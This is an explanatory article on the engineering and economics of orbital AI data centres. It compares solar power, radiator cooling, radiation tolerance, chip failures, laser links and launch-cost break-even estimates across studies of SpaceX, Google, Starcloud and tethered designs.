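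Running AI1's chips at 120 kW through 20 minutes of darkness would take 40 kWh of usable storage. Assuming mid-range values for space batteries, the batteries would weigh roughly 440 kg. Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026) gives the satellite's power density as about 70 kW per ton, which implies a total mass of about 2.1 tonnes. The batteries would make up about a fifth of that. An operator might instead pause the chips in the dark and lose about 4% of the year's computing.

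A higher orbit would avoid Earth's shadow but expose the chips to more radiation. SpaceX's licence doesn't allow an orbit that high anyway. It covers altitudes of 500 to 1,002 km, according to Heffernan (2026), in *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts*, and even at 1,002 km a dawn-dusk orbit has some eclipses.

### How much more energy a panel collects

Above the atmosphere, 1,361 watts of sunlight per square metre for 95% of the year gives an average of 1,293 watts. Manufacturers rate panels under a standard 1,000 watts per square metre, so a panel on the ground with a capacity factor of 25% produces as much as if it received a steady 250 watts. If the panel is equally efficient in both places, the advantage of orbit is:

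(1,361 × 0.95) ÷ (1,000 × 0.25) = 5.2

The result depends mostly on which panel on the ground is used for comparison:

| Panel on the ground | Capacity factor | Energy in orbit compared with the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought's better site | 32% | 4.0 times |
| Forethought's other site | 28% | 4.6 times |
| Average American solar farm | 25% | 5.2 times |
| World average | 15% | 8.6 times |

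Google's figure of up to eight times corresponds to a capacity factor of about 16%, which is realistic at mid-latitude. The lower end of Forethought's range of three to five times makes sense once the cells' ageing is included. Forethought expects cheap silicon cells, the kind SpaceX uses on its Starlink satellites, to lose 8% of their output each year in orbit. They would average 82% of their original output over five years, which would reduce an advantage from 4.0 times to 3.3 times.

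Forethought's range is the fairer comparison because a developer would look for the sunniest sites for a solar-powered data centre. The steadiness of the supply may matter more than the total energy. Forethought allows 80 hours of battery storage for a solar-only data centre on the ground, and 12 hours for one with backup gas turbines. A satellite needs 20 minutes of storage for part of the year, or none if its chips can pause.

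### Why the chips go up instead of the power coming down

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues trace the idea of collecting solar power in space to Isaac Asimov's 1941 short story "Reason", in which robots run a station that beams the Sun's energy to the planets. In 1968 the engineer Peter Glaser made a technical proposal for large satellites in geostationary orbit, 35,786 km up. They would convert sunlight into electricity and then into microwaves, which an antenna on the ground would convert back into electricity. A satellite in that orbit stays above the same spot on the Earth, so the beam would never have to move, and microwaves pass through cloud.

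Sending power to the ground by microwave loses energy at each step. If making the microwaves, catching the beam and converting it back are each 85% efficient, 61% of the electricity reaches the ground. These efficiencies are illustrative, but a laboratory test in 1975 achieved 54% overall over a short distance. A loss of about 40% would reduce a fivefold advantage in sunlight to a threefold one.

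The beam also spreads on the way down. With a wavelength of 12 cm and a transmitter 1 km wide, its central spot would be about 11 km across on the ground. The receiving antenna would cover around 90 square kilometres, as much land as a solar farm that produces an average of 0.9 GW. A smaller transmitter would spread the beam further and need a larger receiver. These sizes don't depend on how much power the satellite sends, so even a low-power first project would be expensive, whereas a company can start orbital computing with a single satellite.

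Sending data takes far less energy than sending power. The laser link that Google proposes between its satellites would carry about 10 trillion bits per second using 5 watts of light. Bargatin and colleagues say sending data is also safer than beaming megawatts through the atmosphere. But computing in orbit means the satellite has to carry chips and a way to cool them, and nobody can repair them.

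### Getting rid of the heat

Data centres on the ground give up their heat to air or water. In a vacuum, heat can leave only as infrared radiation. The amount is given by the Stefan-Boltzmann law:

P = ε × σ × A × T⁴

P is the heat radiated in watts, A is the area of the radiating surface in square metres, and T is its temperature in kelvins, measured from absolute zero. The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. The emissivity ε ranges from 0 for a surface that emits nothing to 1 for a perfect emitter.

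A flat panel radiates from both faces, so each square metre of panel has two square metres of surface. Forethought assumes white paint with an emissivity of 0.92. At 20 °C, or 293 K, each square metre of panel emits 2 × 0.92 × σ × 293⁴, which is 770 watts. It also absorbs about 137 watts from the Sun and the Earth, so the net cooling is 633 watts. A 150 kW satellite would therefore need 237 square metres of radiator:

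| Radiator temperature | Net cooling per square metre of panel | Panel area for 150 kW |
|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 633 W | 237 m² |
| 40 °C | 866 W | 173 m² |
| 80 °C | 1,485 W | 101 m² |

A hotter radiator can be much smaller because the heat it emits rises with the fourth power of its temperature. But the radiator has to stay cooler than the chips, or heat will not flow into it. Forethought notes that modern chips slow down at about 83 to 85 °C and that the coolant is usually 15 to 25 °C cooler. It estimates the practical upper limit for the coolant at 40 to 60 °C.

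SpaceX's AI1 design would exceed that limit at full power. Tech Times reports that its 110-square-metre radiator can shed about 1,400 watts per square metre, or 154 kW in total. By Forethought's formula, the radiator would have to run at 75 °C to shed that much, which leaves little margin for the chips. At the sustained load of 120 kW, about 56 °C would be enough, so the design is plausible for continuous work.

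SpaceX could run the radiator a few degrees cooler by turning it edge-on to the Sun. Forethought's formula assumes that one face is in full sunlight, which adds 123 watts of heat per square metre. White paint reflects visible light but absorbs infrared about as well as it emits it, whereas the formula assumes that the paint reflects most of the Earth's infrared. Correcting this adds back about 50 watts per square metre. With both corrections, AI1's radiator would need to run at about 71 °C at peak load and 51 °C at the sustained load.

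The satellites that SpaceX has since licensed are more powerful, drawing 175 kW on average and 250 kW at peak, according to Heffernan. At 1,400 watts per square metre, each would need 125 square metres of radiator for the average load and 179 for the peak.

Turyshev's estimate is higher, at 2,500 square metres of radiator for each megawatt of computing, or 375 square metres for 150 kW. Part of the difference arises because Turyshev's formula counts the area of radiating surface, so a panel that radiates equally well from both faces would need to be only about 190 square metres. That is still over 70% larger than AI1's radiator.

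Cooling by radiation in orbit would save little power compared with the data centres that orbit would compete with, though some advocates present it as an advantage of space. Forethought puts cooling at 7% to 10% of electricity use at Google's and Meta's sites, and a satellite would still need power to pump liquid through its radiator. *Toward Communication-Efficient Space Data Centers* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts cooling at about 58% of the electricity used by data centres on the ground, which would imply a saving of more than half, but that figure is far too high for sites like Google's and Meta's.

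### How much the radiator weighs

The International Space Station's radiators shed about 13 watts of heat per kilogram. At that rate, cooling 150 kW would take 11.5 tonnes of radiator, over five times the implied mass of the whole AI1 satellite. Forethought estimates that new designs could shed 175 watts per kilogram at 20 °C and 360 at 40 °C, which would reduce the radiator's mass to about 860 kg at the lower temperature and 420 kg at the higher.

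Running the radiators warmer accounts for only part of this improvement. Ammonia leaves the station's radiators at about −40 °C. Forethought estimates that running at 20 to 40 °C instead would multiply the cooling from each square metre by 2.5 to 3.3. The physics of that step is well established, but reaching 175 to 360 watts per kilogram would also require panels and plumbing five to eight times lighter for the same area, which depends on hardware that has never flown.

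NASA engineers have tested lightweight carbon radiators on the ground. From their results, Forethought calculates that a complete system would radiate about 90 watts per kilogram, so one that radiates 150 kW would weigh about 1.7 tonnes. Thinner panels, which engineers have not tested, might raise this to 175 watts per kilogram.

Small meteoroids and debris can puncture a radiator, which is one reason to doubt the lightest designs. The expected number of punctures is proportional to the radiator's area and its time in orbit. Suppose a panel has a 10% chance of a puncture in five years. A radiator ten times as large would have a 65% chance of at least one over the same period. If a single loop of liquid ran through the whole radiator, one hole could disable the satellite. Turyshev argues that large radiators therefore need separate sections with valves between them, which add mass. His range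 for a complete radiator is 2 to 10 kg per square metre, while Forethought assumes 2.4 to 3.6. Quartz reports that AI1 has redundant pumping loops and shielding against meteoroids.

SpaceX's record with Starlink is somewhat reassuring. Forethought found no confirmed failure from a debris strike in roughly 27,000 satellite-years of operation. But Starlink satellites are smaller than AI1 and don't depend on large liquid-filled panels.

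The whole satellite also has to be light. The solar array on SpaceX's Starlink V3 satellite weighs 554 kg and covers 257 square metres, according to Forethought. At the same weight per square metre, AI1's 600-square-metre array would weigh 1.3 tonnes. A 110-square-metre radiator would add 260 to 400 kg, by Forethought's estimates. Based on AI1's published figures, that leaves only about half a tonne for the computer, structure, thrusters, laser terminals and any batteries.

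Turyshev estimates that a complete orbital data centre would weigh 34 to 59 kg per kilowatt of computing, or 5 to 9 tonnes for 150 kW. SpaceX's figure works out at about 14 kg per kilowatt. SpaceX builds more satellites than anyone else, so its figure has some credibility, but AI1 will probably get heavier unless the company has a much lighter solar array than the one on Starlink V3.

GeekRadar's *NVIDIA’s Kyber Galaxy fits 72 GPUs into a smaller box* (2026) describes a computer that Nvidia designed with SpaceX for use in orbit. It holds 72 Rubin chips, as many as a full rack on the ground, and Nvidia aims to make it a third of the rack's weight and size. Heffernan calculates that 175 kW could power about 70 such chips, so each satellite would carry roughly one of these computers. The smaller computer would make the satellite lighter, but it would need as large a radiator as before because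 the chips give off the same amount of heat.

### Radiation and chips that nobody can replace

Above the atmosphere, fast particles from the Sun and deep space hit the chips. They cause permanent damage that builds up with the total dose. A single particle can also cause an error by changing a stored bit or disrupting a calculation.

Google tested both effects by putting one of its Trillium AI chips and its server in a proton beam. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that a chip behind 10 mm of aluminium in their planned orbit would absorb about 150 rad (a unit of absorbed radiation) a year, or 750 rad in five years. In the test, the chip's memory began to behave irregularly at 2,000 rad. Everything else kept working up to 15,000 rad, the highest dose they tried and twenty times the expected five-year total.

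This is good evidence that an ordinary AI chip can survive the dose in a low orbit, but only one chip received the full 15,000 rad. The beam also contained only protons, while cosmic rays include heavier particles that can do more harm with a single hit.

The margin also depends on shielding and altitude. Turyshev gives a dose of about 5,000 rad over five years at 600 km behind a few millimetres of aluminium, well above the dose at which the memory became unreliable. Forethought's figures imply that a 20 mm shield around a satellite would weigh about 400 kg, a fifth of AI1's mass. Between 800 and 1,000 km, a chip behind 10 mm of aluminium might receive more than 2,000 rad within one or two years. SpaceX's licence allows those altitudes, but its chips would last longer near the bottom of the permitted range.

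Sudden errors matter less for answering questions than for training. The Google team saw one undetected error for every 17 rad, which comes to about nine per chip per year in orbit. For a chip that handles one request a second, that is about one wrong result in three million. A training run with 10,000 chips would have an error every six minutes, and any of them could spread into the model all the chips are training together. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say the effect on training needs more study.

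Ordinary breakdowns are probably a bigger problem than radiation. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 H100 chips, it recorded 419 failures in 54 days, about one every three hours. On the ground, a technician replaces the faulty part and the run continues. Forethought assumes that 9% of chips fail permanently each year. That is about half the annualised failure rate in Meta's run, presumably because many of those failures had causes other than the chips.

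If 9% of the surviving chips fail each year, 62% (0.91⁵) would still work after five years, and the satellite would have lost 38% of its computing capacity. About 45 of the 72 chips in Nvidia's space computer would still work.

The loss builds up gradually, so the satellite averages about 80% of its original capacity over the five years. An operator would have to launch about 25% more hardware to match the computing of chips that never failed. Forethought adds 38% to the hardware other than chips. That looks somewhat high, because Forethought applies the loss at the end of the fifth year to the whole period.

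The solar panels fade almost as fast as the chips fail. At a loss of 8% a year, they would produce 66% of their original power after five years, just enough for the 62% of chips still working. Forethought sized its panels to power every chip for the full five years, so a designer who accounted for the failures could launch a smaller array.

The failure rate in orbit could be higher or lower than 9%. Satellites aren't exposed to dust or humidity, and in a dawn-dusk orbit their temperature changes little for most of the year. But launch shakes the hardware violently, and radiation causes failures that don't happen on the ground. Spare chips can make up for some of the losses, but they add to the mass that has to be launched.

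The chips also become outdated. A company on the ground can put new chips into an existing building and keep the power supply and cooling equipment. In orbit, the panels and radiator stay attached to the old chips, so the operator has to launch a complete new satellite to upgrade.

### Links to the ground

Answering users' requests suits satellites well because each request is independent. One satellite can hold a complete model and answer a request without exchanging data with other satellites. A signal takes a few milliseconds to reach a satellite overhead. Users far from the dawn-dusk line would have to connect through other satellites, which could add up to about 40 milliseconds each way. This delay is hardly noticeable when an answer takes several seconds to generate.

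Clouds and the satellite's motion lower the average speed of a laser link to the ground. Turyshev considers a terminal with a peak speed of 200 gigabits (billion bits) per second. A ground station is in view only a fifth of the time, and the terminal loses more time to clouds and to finding the station again, so it averages about 26 gigabits per second. Bargatin and colleagues estimate that 2 MW of AI computing typically needs about 20 gigabits per second to serve users. One terminal could therefore support about 2.6 MW, or around twenty satellites like AI1.

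A very large constellation would be harder to connect. SpaceX's full licence would allow 175 GW, which on the same estimate would need about 1,750 terabits per second. That is over seventeen times the total capacity that Bargatin and colleagues give for Starlink in 2025. But their estimate allows for video and shared screens, and text needs far less. A satellite that generated a million words a second would send only about 50 megabits (million bits) per second. SpaceX could therefore use its early satellites for text and coding work and leave video for later.

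### Links between satellites

Training a large model requires far more communication between chips. At every step, each group of chips works out how the model should change, and all the groups combine their results before the next step begins. If a model has a trillion parameters and each satellite has to send a 16-bit number for every one, each satellite sends 16 terabits per step. Commercial lasers between satellites carry 1 to 100 gigabits per second over thousands of kilometres, so sending the data once would take at least 160 seconds, while a step on the ground usually takes seconds.

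Networks on the ground are much faster. Google's AI chips each exchange hundreds of gigabits per second. Sun and colleagues note that one section of a modern data-centre network can carry about 200 terabits per second and that dozens of sections work together.

The main obstacle to training a large model in orbit is the need for fast links between satellites. Sun and colleagues list large-model training among the jobs that suit orbit, because it can tolerate delays. Turyshev finds that long training runs could fit within the limits of the ground link if the training data is already on board. Both are right about traffic between space and the ground, which can be small compared with the amount of computing. Training methods that combine results less often would reduce the traffic between satellites, but they would have to work at the scale of the largest models.

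Google proposes flying the satellites very close together. The laser links used in data centres need hundreds of microwatts of light at the receiver, but over 5,000 km a satellite's beam spreads so widely that only about 1.6 microwatts arrive. Each halving of the distance quadruples the light received. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate that at a few hundred kilometres or less, ordinary data-centre equipment could send about 10 terabits per second through a 10 cm telescope. Sending the 16 terabits would then take 1.6 seconds. Within a few kilometres, several beams could share the same telescope and carry even more data.

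In a laboratory test, Google's team sent 800 gigabits per second in each direction across a short gap, eight times as fast as the best commercial links between satellites. The equipment in the test was stationary, but in orbit each satellite would have to keep its beam on its neighbours while all of them moved.

The team simulated 81 satellites within a circle of 1 km radius, at an altitude of 650 km. Each follows a slightly different orbit, and the distance between neighbours varies from about 100 to 200 metres. Gravity mostly keeps the group together, because all the orbits take the same time. The Earth's bulge gradually distorts the formation, but with a small adjustment to the formation's shape, correcting this would take very little fuel. The greater danger is losing control of a satellite so close to its neighbours.

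Even this formation would be small for AI training. If each satellite carried 150 kW of computing, 81 of them would provide 12 MW, about 1% of the computing equipment at Colossus 2. Matching that site would take about 8,300 satellites. At the same spacing, they would fill a circle with a radius of about 10 km, and no one has flown a formation nearly that large.

### Docked modules and tethered chains

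Starcloud's proposed design avoids the bandwidth problem by connecting the computers with cables. Modules of about 40 MW would dock with a central spine, which would link them and supply power from one large solar array. The planned five-gigawatt station would need 125 modules and, at AI1's output of 250 watts per square metre, a solar array about 4.5 km on each side. Astronauts or robots would have to assemble a structure far larger than anything people have built in space. Forethought regards the station as a longer-term vision and found Starcloud's published cost estimates too optimistic.

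Bargatin and colleagues instead suggest hanging thousands of small computers from a tether that points towards the Earth. Each computer would have two thin solar panels, a radiator and about 2 kW of power. Gravity pulls harder on the lower end of the tether while the orbital motion pulls the upper end outward, so the tether stays taut without a rigid frame. Sunlight pressing on the angled panels would turn each computer towards the Sun. Optical fibres inside the tether would link the computers. The designers intend the system only for answering requests.

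In a simulation, a particle weighing a tenth of a gram hit the edge of a panel at 11 km per second. In a chain of 101 computers, the resulting twist spread along the tether within an hour or two and settled at about a third of a degree, too little to affect the power supply. Three parallel tethers would guard against cuts.

The mass estimate is much less convincing. Each computer would weigh about 10 kg, or 5 kg per kilowatt, about a third of the figure SpaceX gives for AI1. The panels would take up 2 kg and the radiator 5 kg, leaving only 3 kg for the chips, the tether and a shield of water and aluminium about 2 cm thick. A 20 MW chain would also need 10,000 computers, and would be 50 km long at the 5-metre spacing used in the simulations. The longest tether flown so far was 31.7 km.

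| Design | What would fly | How the chips would connect | Tested in orbit by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Suncatcher | Clusters of satellites, 81 in the example | Lasers at about 10 terabits per second over 100–200 m | One satellite with four AI chips |
| SpaceX's AI1 | Separate satellites of 120 kW, 150 kW at peak | Lasers, with Starlink relaying data to the ground | Nothing yet |
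| Starcloud | 40 MW modules on a shared spine | Cables | One 60 kg satellite with an H100 |
| Tethered chain | 2–20 MW chains of small computers | Optical fibre in the tether | Nothing yet |

SpaceX's approach needs the least new technology, because each satellite works alone and the company already mass-produces satellites with solar panels and laser links. This design suits answering requests but is of little use for large training runs. Suncatcher could run larger jobs if its close formations work. Starcloud's station would suit training best but is the hardest to build.

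### What has flown

A Chinese laboratory launched the first twelve satellites of its Three-Body Computing Constellation in May 2025. In November it uploaded Alibaba's Qwen3 language model to them and ran the model in orbit. Starcloud launched its satellite carrying an H100 the same month. According to Sun and colleagues, the satellite trained a very small language model and ran Google's Gemma. Google launched its test satellite in October 2026.

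These flights show that ordinary AI chips can work in orbit, at least in small numbers. They do not test the hardest parts of a full-scale design. AI1's radiator would have to get rid of up to about 200 times as much heat as a single H100 gives off. Google's single satellite can't test the links between satellites flying close together, and a handful of chips is too few to measure a failure rate of 9% a year.

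SpaceX plans to launch two AI1 prototypes in early 2027. They would be the first test of whether a light radiator can keep more than 100 kW of AI chips cool in orbit. Nvidia's space computer is also due to launch in 2027, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth*.

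## The launch price at which orbit becomes cheaper

An orbital data centre gets free sunlight, but its owner has to pay to launch the panels, radiators and computers. Estimates of today's launch price vary. Forethought uses about $1,500 per kilogram, while Agüera y Arcas and colleagues use $3,600 for SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket. Forethought calculates that a data centre in orbit would cost about as much as one on the ground if the launch price fell to around $100 per kilogram. Other analysts think orbit would still cost more at that price, partly because they expect heavier or more expensive satellites.

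### What orbit saves and what it adds

A company that builds a data center on the ground pays for a power supply, cooling, a building, land and permits, and then for electricity or fuel, staff and taxes every year. A company that builds one in orbit avoids nearly all of these costs, but it pays for solar panels, radiators, the body of the satellite and the launch, and has to buy them all again after about five years. It also has to launch extra hardware, because nobody can replace the chips that fail.

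The chips and servers cost about the same in either place. Forethought puts them at $25.6 billion per gigawatt, which is 68% of the five-year cost of a data centre connected to the grid. Orbit can therefore save money only on the remaining third. For each kilowatt of computing, orbit is cheaper if it meets this condition, a simplified version of one that Turyshev uses:

f × (m × L + H) < G

G is the five-year cost of the ground site, excluding chips. m is the satellite's mass per kilowatt, L is the launch price per kilogram, and H is the cost of building the satellite, also excluding chips. The factor f allows for failed chips, and Forethought sets it at 1.38.

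The launch cost, m × L, varies enormously. SpaceX's figures for its AI1 satellite imply about 14 kg per kilowatt, while Turyshev bases the main cost example on 40 kg. The percentages compare the cost of launch with Forethought's $25,600 per kilowatt for chips and servers:

| Launch price per kilogram | At 14 kg per kilowatt | At 40 kg per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | $21,000 (82%) | $60,000 (234%) |
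| $200 | $2,800 (11%) | $8,000 (31%) |
| $100 | $1,400 (5%) | $4,000 (16%) |

At today's price, launching the heavier satellite would cost more than twice as much as the chips inside it. At $100, launch would add modestly to the cost of either design, and the cost of building the satellite would matter about as much.

### The price at which orbital power becomes cheaper

Forethought first compares the cost of power alone. To supply one kilowatt continuously for five years, a satellite needs 17.6 kg of solar panels like those on Starlink, which cost about $1,200 to make. On the ground, the same kilowatt takes $5,590 worth of panels, batteries and backup gas turbines. Orbital power is therefore cheaper if launching the 17.6 kg costs less than the difference of about $4,390, or about $250 per kilogram.

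A solar site on the ground without gas turbines needs far more batteries and costs $20,300 per kilowatt, so orbital power would match its cost at a launch price of about $1,090 per kilogram. Panels half as heavy as Starlink's would raise that break-even price to about $2,320 per kilogram. On these figures, orbital power with the lighter panels would already cost less than the all-solar ground site at today's launch price.

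But these comparisons assign the whole cost of the ground plant to its first five years, and solar farms last much longer. If the plant with gas backup ran for 20 years and its owner paid 8% interest, each five-year period would cost about $2,270 instead of $5,590. The launch price at which Starlink-type panels match the ground plant's cost would then fall from $250 to about $60. The $250 threshold is therefore much too high, unless the owner would abandon the ground plant after five years.

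Forethought also compares levelised costs, meaning a power source's lifetime cost divided by its lifetime output. At a launch price of $50 per kilogram, orbital solar would produce electricity for $25 to $45 per megawatt-hour, less than any source now available on the ground. This comparison covers the full lives of ground plants but leaves out the batteries and backup that an off-grid data centre would need.

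### Forethought's six scenarios

For whole data centres, Forethought spreads the cost of ground buildings and power plants over 20 years and replaces the satellites every five. It gives three scenarios for each location. The last column leaves out the $25.6 billion for chips and servers, which is the same in all six:

| Scenario for 1 GW over five years | Total | Everything except chips and servers |
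|---|---|---|
| Ground, connected to the grid | $37.6 billion | $12.0 billion |
| Ground, off-grid with full battery backup | $42.5 billion | $16.9 billion |
| Ground, off-grid with solar and gas backup | $36.8 billion | $11.2 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $250 per kilogram | $48.2 billion | $22.6 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $100 per kilogram | $35.0 billion | $9.4 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $50 per kilogram | $30.3 billion | $4.7 billion |

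The orbital scenarios also differ in mass. The $100 scenario assumes a design 17% lighter than equipment on the ground, and the $50 scenario assumes one 54% lighter. Part of the $50 scenario's saving over the $100 scenario therefore comes from engineering that nobody has done yet.

Forethought's estimates for radiators imply a rough breakdown of the $9.4 billion in the $100 scenario. The radiators shed about 360 watts per kilogram and make up 8% of the satellite's mass, so the whole satellite has a mass of about 35 kg per kilowatt. At that mass, launch costs $3.5 billion. Building the satellites without their chips must cost about $3.3 billion, and the 38% allowance for failed chips adds $2.6 billion.

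The launch price affects the result most. Each extra $100 per kilogram adds about $4.8 billion to the cost of this design. At today's price of $1,500 per kilogram, the design would cost about $103 billion per gigawatt, 2.8 times as much as the cheapest ground site. The consultancy BCG similarly estimates that orbit costs 2.5 to 3 times as much as the ground today, but it expects that ratio to fall only to about 1.5 over the next decade.

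Heavier radiators could also cancel the advantage. Forethought estimates that if engineers can't improve on 1990s radiator designs, the $100 scenario would cost another $3.5 billion. That would bring it to $38.5 billion, more than a ground site with grid power. The $50 scenario would cost only $1.7 billion more and would still be the cheapest of the six.

Chip failures in orbit may cost more than Forethought estimates. It assumes that operators on the ground and in orbit need the same number of replacement chips, so the only extra loss in orbit is the panels and other hardware that supported the dead chips. But a technician on the ground can sometimes fix a fault by changing a cable or a power supply, and the chip can then be used again. In orbit, the same fault could disable the chip permanently. If such faults forced the operator to buy 10% more chips and servers, the extra cost would be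 $2.6 billion, which is more than the $1.8 billion that the $100 scenario saves over the cheapest ground site.

The cost of building satellites is as uncertain as the cost of launching them, though it gets less attention. Forethought's $3.3 billion works out at a little under $100 per kilogram. Elsewhere, Forethought puts the cost of replacing a satellite today in the low millions of dollars. If a Starlink satellite weighing 575 to 800 kg costs $1 million to replace, and half of that is launch, then building it costs roughly $600 to $900 per kilogram. Much of that probably pays for antennas and radio equipment, which a data-centre satellite needs less of. Still, at $600 per kilogram, the same orbital design would cost about $55 billion per gigawatt even if launch were free.

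### How reuse sets the cost of a Starship launch

All the low launch prices depend on Starship, SpaceX's new rocket. It has a booster, which lifts it off the ground, and an upper stage, called the ship, which carries the cargo to orbit. Forethought assumes that SpaceX spends $60 million to build a booster and $30 million to build a ship. If each flew only once, a launch would cost $95 million including operations, or $475 for each kilogram of a 200-tonne cargo. Flying them again spreads the construction cost over more launches:

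| Flights per vehicle | Construction cost per flight | Operations and repairs per flight | Cargo | Cost per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booster 1, ship 1 | $90 million | $5 million | 200 tonnes | $475 |
| Booster 10, ship 1 | $36 million | $5 million | 180 tonnes | $228 |
| Booster 10, ship 10 | $9 million | $5 million | 150 tonnes | $93 |
| Booster 25, ship 25 | $3.6 million | $4 million | 150 tonnes | $51 |
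| Booster 50, ship 50 | $1.8 million | $3 million | 150 tonnes | $32 |
| Booster 100, ship 100 | $0.9 million | $2 million | 150 tonnes | $19 |

A reusable Starship carries less cargo because it has to keep fuel for landing, but flying both stages ten times still cuts the cost per kilogram by 80%. After that, operations and repairs matter more than construction, and at 25 flights they account for over half of the total. The $51 figure therefore depends on a ship that needs little work between flights. If heat shield repairs added $10 million to each flight, the cost would be about $117 per kilogram, and orbit would lose most or all of its advantage in Forethought's model. Because of propellant and ground operations, the cost can't fall below about $13 per kilogram.

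Twenty-five flights is a plausible target for the booster. SpaceX has flown one Falcon booster more than 30 times, and about 15 flights is typical. But SpaceX discards Falcon's upper stage after each launch, so Falcon's record is little evidence of how many times a ship could survive the return from orbit.

Google's team did a similar calculation for a later version of Starship and got about $460 per kilogram with no reuse, $60 with ten flights and $15 with a hundred. When they raised the cost of refurbishment from 1% of the vehicle's value to 15%, the hundred-flight figure rose to $38.

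These are SpaceX's own costs, and other companies would pay more. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite estimates that up to 75% of SpaceX's launch price is profit. At that margin, a launch that costs SpaceX $60 per kilogram would sell for $240. SpaceX also owns an AI business, so it could launch its own chips at cost while Google paid four times as much. For Google to pay $100 per kilogram, SpaceX's cost would have to fall to $25, which by Forethought's figures would take between 50 and 100 flights per vehicle. Competition from Blue Origin might reduce the margin before then.

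The Google team also projected the launch price from SpaceX's history, in which the price per kilogram has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total mass launched. The team started from $1,800 per kilogram for the Falcon Heavy rocket, when SpaceX had launched about 400 tonnes. For the price to reach $200 per kilogram, SpaceX would have to double that total nearly ten times, to about 370,000 tonnes. At 200 tonnes a flight, that would take about 1,800 Starship launches, or 180 a year to reach the total by 2035.

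The same curve would not reach $100 until SpaceX had launched over 3 million tonnes, about 16,000 Starship flights. A new rocket can beat an old trend, as Falcon 9 did, and the calculation is very sensitive to its starting point. Launches could reach $100 quickly if each ship flies ten times with few repairs, but that price is far off if SpaceX improves only at its past rate. Citigroup is closer to the slower view and, according to Quartz, does not expect launch costs to fall to the level orbital data centres need until around 2040.

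### Why other studies reach different answers

Google's study compares the cost of launch with the price of electricity. A recent Starlink satellite weighs 575 kg and its panels produce about 28 kW, so it weighs roughly 20 kg per kilowatt. At $200 per kilogram, launching it would cost about $810 per kilowatt for each year of its five-year life. American data centres spend $570 to $3,000 per kilowatt on electricity each year, depending on local prices and the efficiency of the site. Launch would cost about as much as fairly cheap electricity.

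That is a useful first check, but the team says it is not a full economic analysis. It omits the cost of building the satellite, and a Starlink satellite doesn't carry AI servers or the radiators to cool them. At 40 kg per kilowatt, launch would cost $1,600 per kilowatt each year, more than data centres pay for electricity where power is cheap.

Turyshev instead compares construction costs. The power supply, cooling and buildings for a ground site cost $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt, without the chips. A satellite weighing 40 kg per kilowatt would have to cost less than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram to build and launch. Launch alone costs about $3,360 per kilogram at the Falcon 9's list price. Every $1,000 per kilowatt spent on communications and operations lowers the limit for building and launching by $25 per kilogram. A unit of computing would cost 27% more over five years if 10% of satellites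 failed completely each year, and 58% more if 20% did.

This method omits the ground site's electricity bill, which makes the ground look too cheap. It also errs in orbit's favor, because it treats a building that lasts for decades like a satellite that lasts five years. A later paper by Turyshev includes electricity prices. Its main result, according to *Can Orbital AI Data Centers Ever Beat Earth on Price?* (Tomaswick, 2026), is that orbit would still cost 19% to 29% more than the ground at a launch price of $100 per kilogram.

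Turyshev also considered whether robots could reduce the cost by replacing old computers in orbit and keeping the solar panels. This would cut the mass of each replacement by 43%, but the cost per calculation by only 10%, because most of the money is spent on new processors and memory. Replacing only the processors would be worse, since the old memory and networking would slow the new processors down.

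Forethought's and Turyshev's estimates therefore differ by roughly $10 billion to $13 billion per gigawatt at the same launch price. Satellite mass explains only part of the gap, since using 59 kg per kilowatt, the top of Turyshev's range, would add about $3 billion to Forethought's figure at a launch price of $100 per kilogram. Most of the rest probably comes from the cost of building the satellites. Building them at $300 per kilogram instead of $100 would add about $10 billion. Nobody has yet mass-produced a satellite of this kind, so it isn't clear which estimate is right, but Forethought's hardware costs look optimistic.

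*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026) gives a more favourable estimate of launch costs. At Elon Musk's figure of 10 kg per kilowatt and a price of $200 per kilogram, launching a gigawatt costs $2 billion, compared with $35 billion to $60 billion to build a ground site. But van Berkel's own figures for the next Starlink satellite imply 20 kg per kilowatt, which would double the launch cost to $4 billion. The paper also attributes only 35% to 40% of the cost of a ground site to computing hardware, which makes the remaining costs, the part that orbit can replace, look unusually large. The Epoch AI analysis it cites for these costs attributes 60% of the total cost of ownership to servers.

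Van Berkel also estimates how much slow links between satellites would raise the cost of training large models, by comparing 8,000 racks on the ground with 8,000 satellites of similar power. Half of the racks can send 28,800 terabytes a second to the other half, while satellites arranged in a cube and linked by lasers like Starlink's could send only 10. Training in orbit would therefore cost at least 100 times as much as on the ground. The same method suggests that training would run at about a quarter of its speed on the ground with Google's proposed links, which are 100 times as fast as Starlink's. The launch prices at which orbit becomes competitive therefore apply only to answering users' requests.

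The most optimistic forecast comes from the research group 33FG, as reported by the news site ForkLog. The group expects orbital power to cost the same as power on the ground at a launch price of $1,000 per kilogram, and AI computing to be cheaper in orbit by 2030. Its costs at different launch prices imply a launched mass of only about 7 kg per kilowatt. Varma's *Musk’s Space Data Centers Are a Bet That Moore’s Law Stays Slow* estimates about 30 kg per kilowatt for a complete satellite, starting from 13 kg for an ordinary Nvidia server. The 33FG figure therefore can't include the computers unless they become much lighter.

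| Estimate | Mass per kilowatt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 33FG, reported by ForkLog | about 7 kg, implied | Orbital power matches the ground at $1,000 per kg |
| Van Berkel | 10 kg | Launch costs $2 billion per GW at $200 per kg |
| Agüera y Arcas and colleagues | about 20 kg, without AI servers | Launch at $200 per kg costs about as much as fairly cheap electricity |
| Forethought | about 35 kg, implied | Whole data centres cost about the same near $100 per kg |
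| Turyshev | 40 kg | Building and launch together must cost under $250–1,000 per kg |

### Musk's prediction

In January 2026, Musk predicted that space would become the cheapest place for AI by early 2028 or early 2029. To support this, he calculated that launching a million tons of satellites a year, at 100 kW per ton, would add 100 GW of computing each year with no maintenance.

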